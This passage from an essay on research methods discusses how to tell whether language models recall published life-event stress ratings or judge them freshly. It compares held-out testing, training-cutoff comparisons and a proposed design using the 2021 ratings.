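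One new life event researchers could use is learning from a DNA test that one's father is not one's biological father. They would have to check that no earlier scale includes the events they choose. For example, Wallace and colleagues describe a revised scale by Hobson and colleagues, with 51 events and ratings from 3,122 Americans. Hardly anyone seems to have used it, but its ratings were published.

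A model can also give a new event the published rating of a similar one. Eviction is not on the Holmes-Rahe scale, but foreclosure is, at 30. If people rated eviction at about 60 and a model rated it at 30, a plausible explanation would be that the model had reused the rating for foreclosure. The new list should therefore include events that don't closely resemble any on the scale.

### Held out from which training?

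Developers of some newer models give them extra training on human behaviour and test them on "held-out" studies. The largest recent example is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained it partly on 63 social science experiments and tested it on 15 others.

Chiron predicted the direction of effects correctly 90.5 percent of the time. Its average error in effect size was 0.224 standard deviations, against 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general models. According to Ye and colleagues, the general models' errors are so large because these models give nearly the same answer for every simulated person, and dividing a difference by such a small spread inflates the effect size.

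Ye and colleagues kept the 15 experiments out of Chiron's own training, but the underlying language model may already have learned from them, because they come from established psychology and management journals. The test shows that Chiron can apply its extra training to other studies, but not that it can predict results the underlying model could not have seen. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on experiments, and the same reservation applies.

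Models of this kind are poorly suited to a study of recall. Individual answers to experiments are rarely public, so Ye and colleagues generated artificial participants for training, with answers that matched the published averages. Training a model this way on life-event norms would deliberately teach it the published ratings.

### Comparing results or comparing models

Researchers can test one model on results published before and after its training cutoff, or test models with different cutoffs on the same results.

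*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's results on earlier cases, which it might have read about, with its results on later ones. The model's five best guesses included a correct one in 74.4 percent of the earlier cases and 72.8 percent of the later ones. The 95 percent interval for this 1.6-point difference runs from −5.3 to 8.5 points. The earlier and later cases also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so the paper does not treat the comparison as proof that its test is free of contamination.

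Testing several models on the same results avoids that problem. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used a survey of 125 countries that asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, and what share of people in their country they thought would do so. Models had to predict the average answer to the second question. The survey findings came out in February 2024, so Powdthavee and Geiger could compare models from before and after that date.

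| Model | Training cutoff | Mean absolute error (points) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | before publication | 7.27 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | after publication | 8.33 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | before publication | 5.18 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | after publication | 6.83 | 0.55 |

In both families, the model that could have read the survey did slightly worse. The prompts had included the share of people in each country who were themselves willing to give. When the models received only the country's name, which is all they would need to recall a published figure, their predictions were almost unrelated to the real figures, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.10. This is stronger evidence against recall than the comparison between models.

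Powdthavee and Geiger also named the survey and asked models to recall its figures. A Claude model's answers were off by 8.0 points on average. Giving the worldwide average for every country would have been off by only 5.4.

One reason the climate study suggests for the absence of recall is that the survey's website shows a country's figures only when a visitor points at a map or enters a query, so software that collects web text could easily miss them. The 2021 life-event averages are easier to collect because they are in an ordinary table in a free article, so the climate result is not a reason to expect that models won't recall them.

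Models on either side of a publication date also differ in ability. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts with the real effects in an experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts. If the results had been published between the two models' training cutoffs, the improvement could easily have been mistaken for recall. In the climate study the newer models did worse, and such a decline could hide a small benefit from recall.

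### Life-event ratings before and after December 2023

The 2021 life-event ratings, which Wallace and colleagues published on 18 December 2023, would allow the same kind of comparison. Nobody appears to have run it, so the design below is a proposal.

A researcher would turn off web search and give the 2021 instructions to models trained before and after the 2021 averages were published. Every model could have memorized the 1967 weights, but only the later ones could have memorized the 2021 averages. The researcher would focus on events on which the two tables disagree, such as foreclosure and the death of a close friend.

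The researcher would also need new events with unpublished human ratings to separate recall from better judgment. A model with better judgment should improve on both lists, while one that had memorized the 2021 averages should improve mainly on the published list. The errors below are invented and leave out any general tendency to rate everything too high or too low.

| Events | Earlier model's error | Later model's error | Improvement |
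|---|---|---|---|
| 43 events with published 2021 ratings | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 43 new events with unpublished ratings | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The error fell three points more on the published list than on the new events, which suggests recall. If the error on the new events had fallen from 9 to 5, greater ability would explain both improvements. The earlier model could already use the 1967 weights on the published events, so there was less room for improvement on that list. A larger improvement there would therefore be even more reason to suspect recall.

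Exact answers could show whether an individual model has memorized the ratings. The paper prints its averages to two decimal places, so a model that answered 67.86 for divorce would be recalling the figure. The introduction also mistakenly gives trouble with the boss 30 life change units and a change of residence 32. Their 1967 weights are 23 and 20, while 30 and 32 are their places in the 1967 ranking. A model that repeated both errors probably learned them from that passage or a copy of it.

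Choosing the models would be the hardest part. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the later models, has a stated cutoff of January 2025, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge was already patchy from February 2023, so it could easily have missed an article published in December 2023. A model with a much later cutoff would be better, preferably one that can reproduce some of the 2021 averages on request.

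For the earlier group, the safest choice is an open model released before the article appeared, since nobody could have added to its training data afterwards. Such models are weak by present standards, which widens the gap in ability. Stronger models with a 2023 cutoff but a 2024 release would narrow the gap, but a later stage of their training might have included the article.

Companies are also retiring commercial models from that period. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku in February 2026, and Powdthavee and Geiger had to switch to a newer Claude model for one of their follow-up tests. Open models remain available to anyone who has kept a copy.

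The publication date needs checking before anyone runs the comparison. The article calls its revised checklist the "2022 updated" version, so the averages may have existed more than a year before the journal printed them. If they appeared earlier in a preprint, thesis or data file, the dividing line would move back, and some models in the earlier group would belong in the later one.
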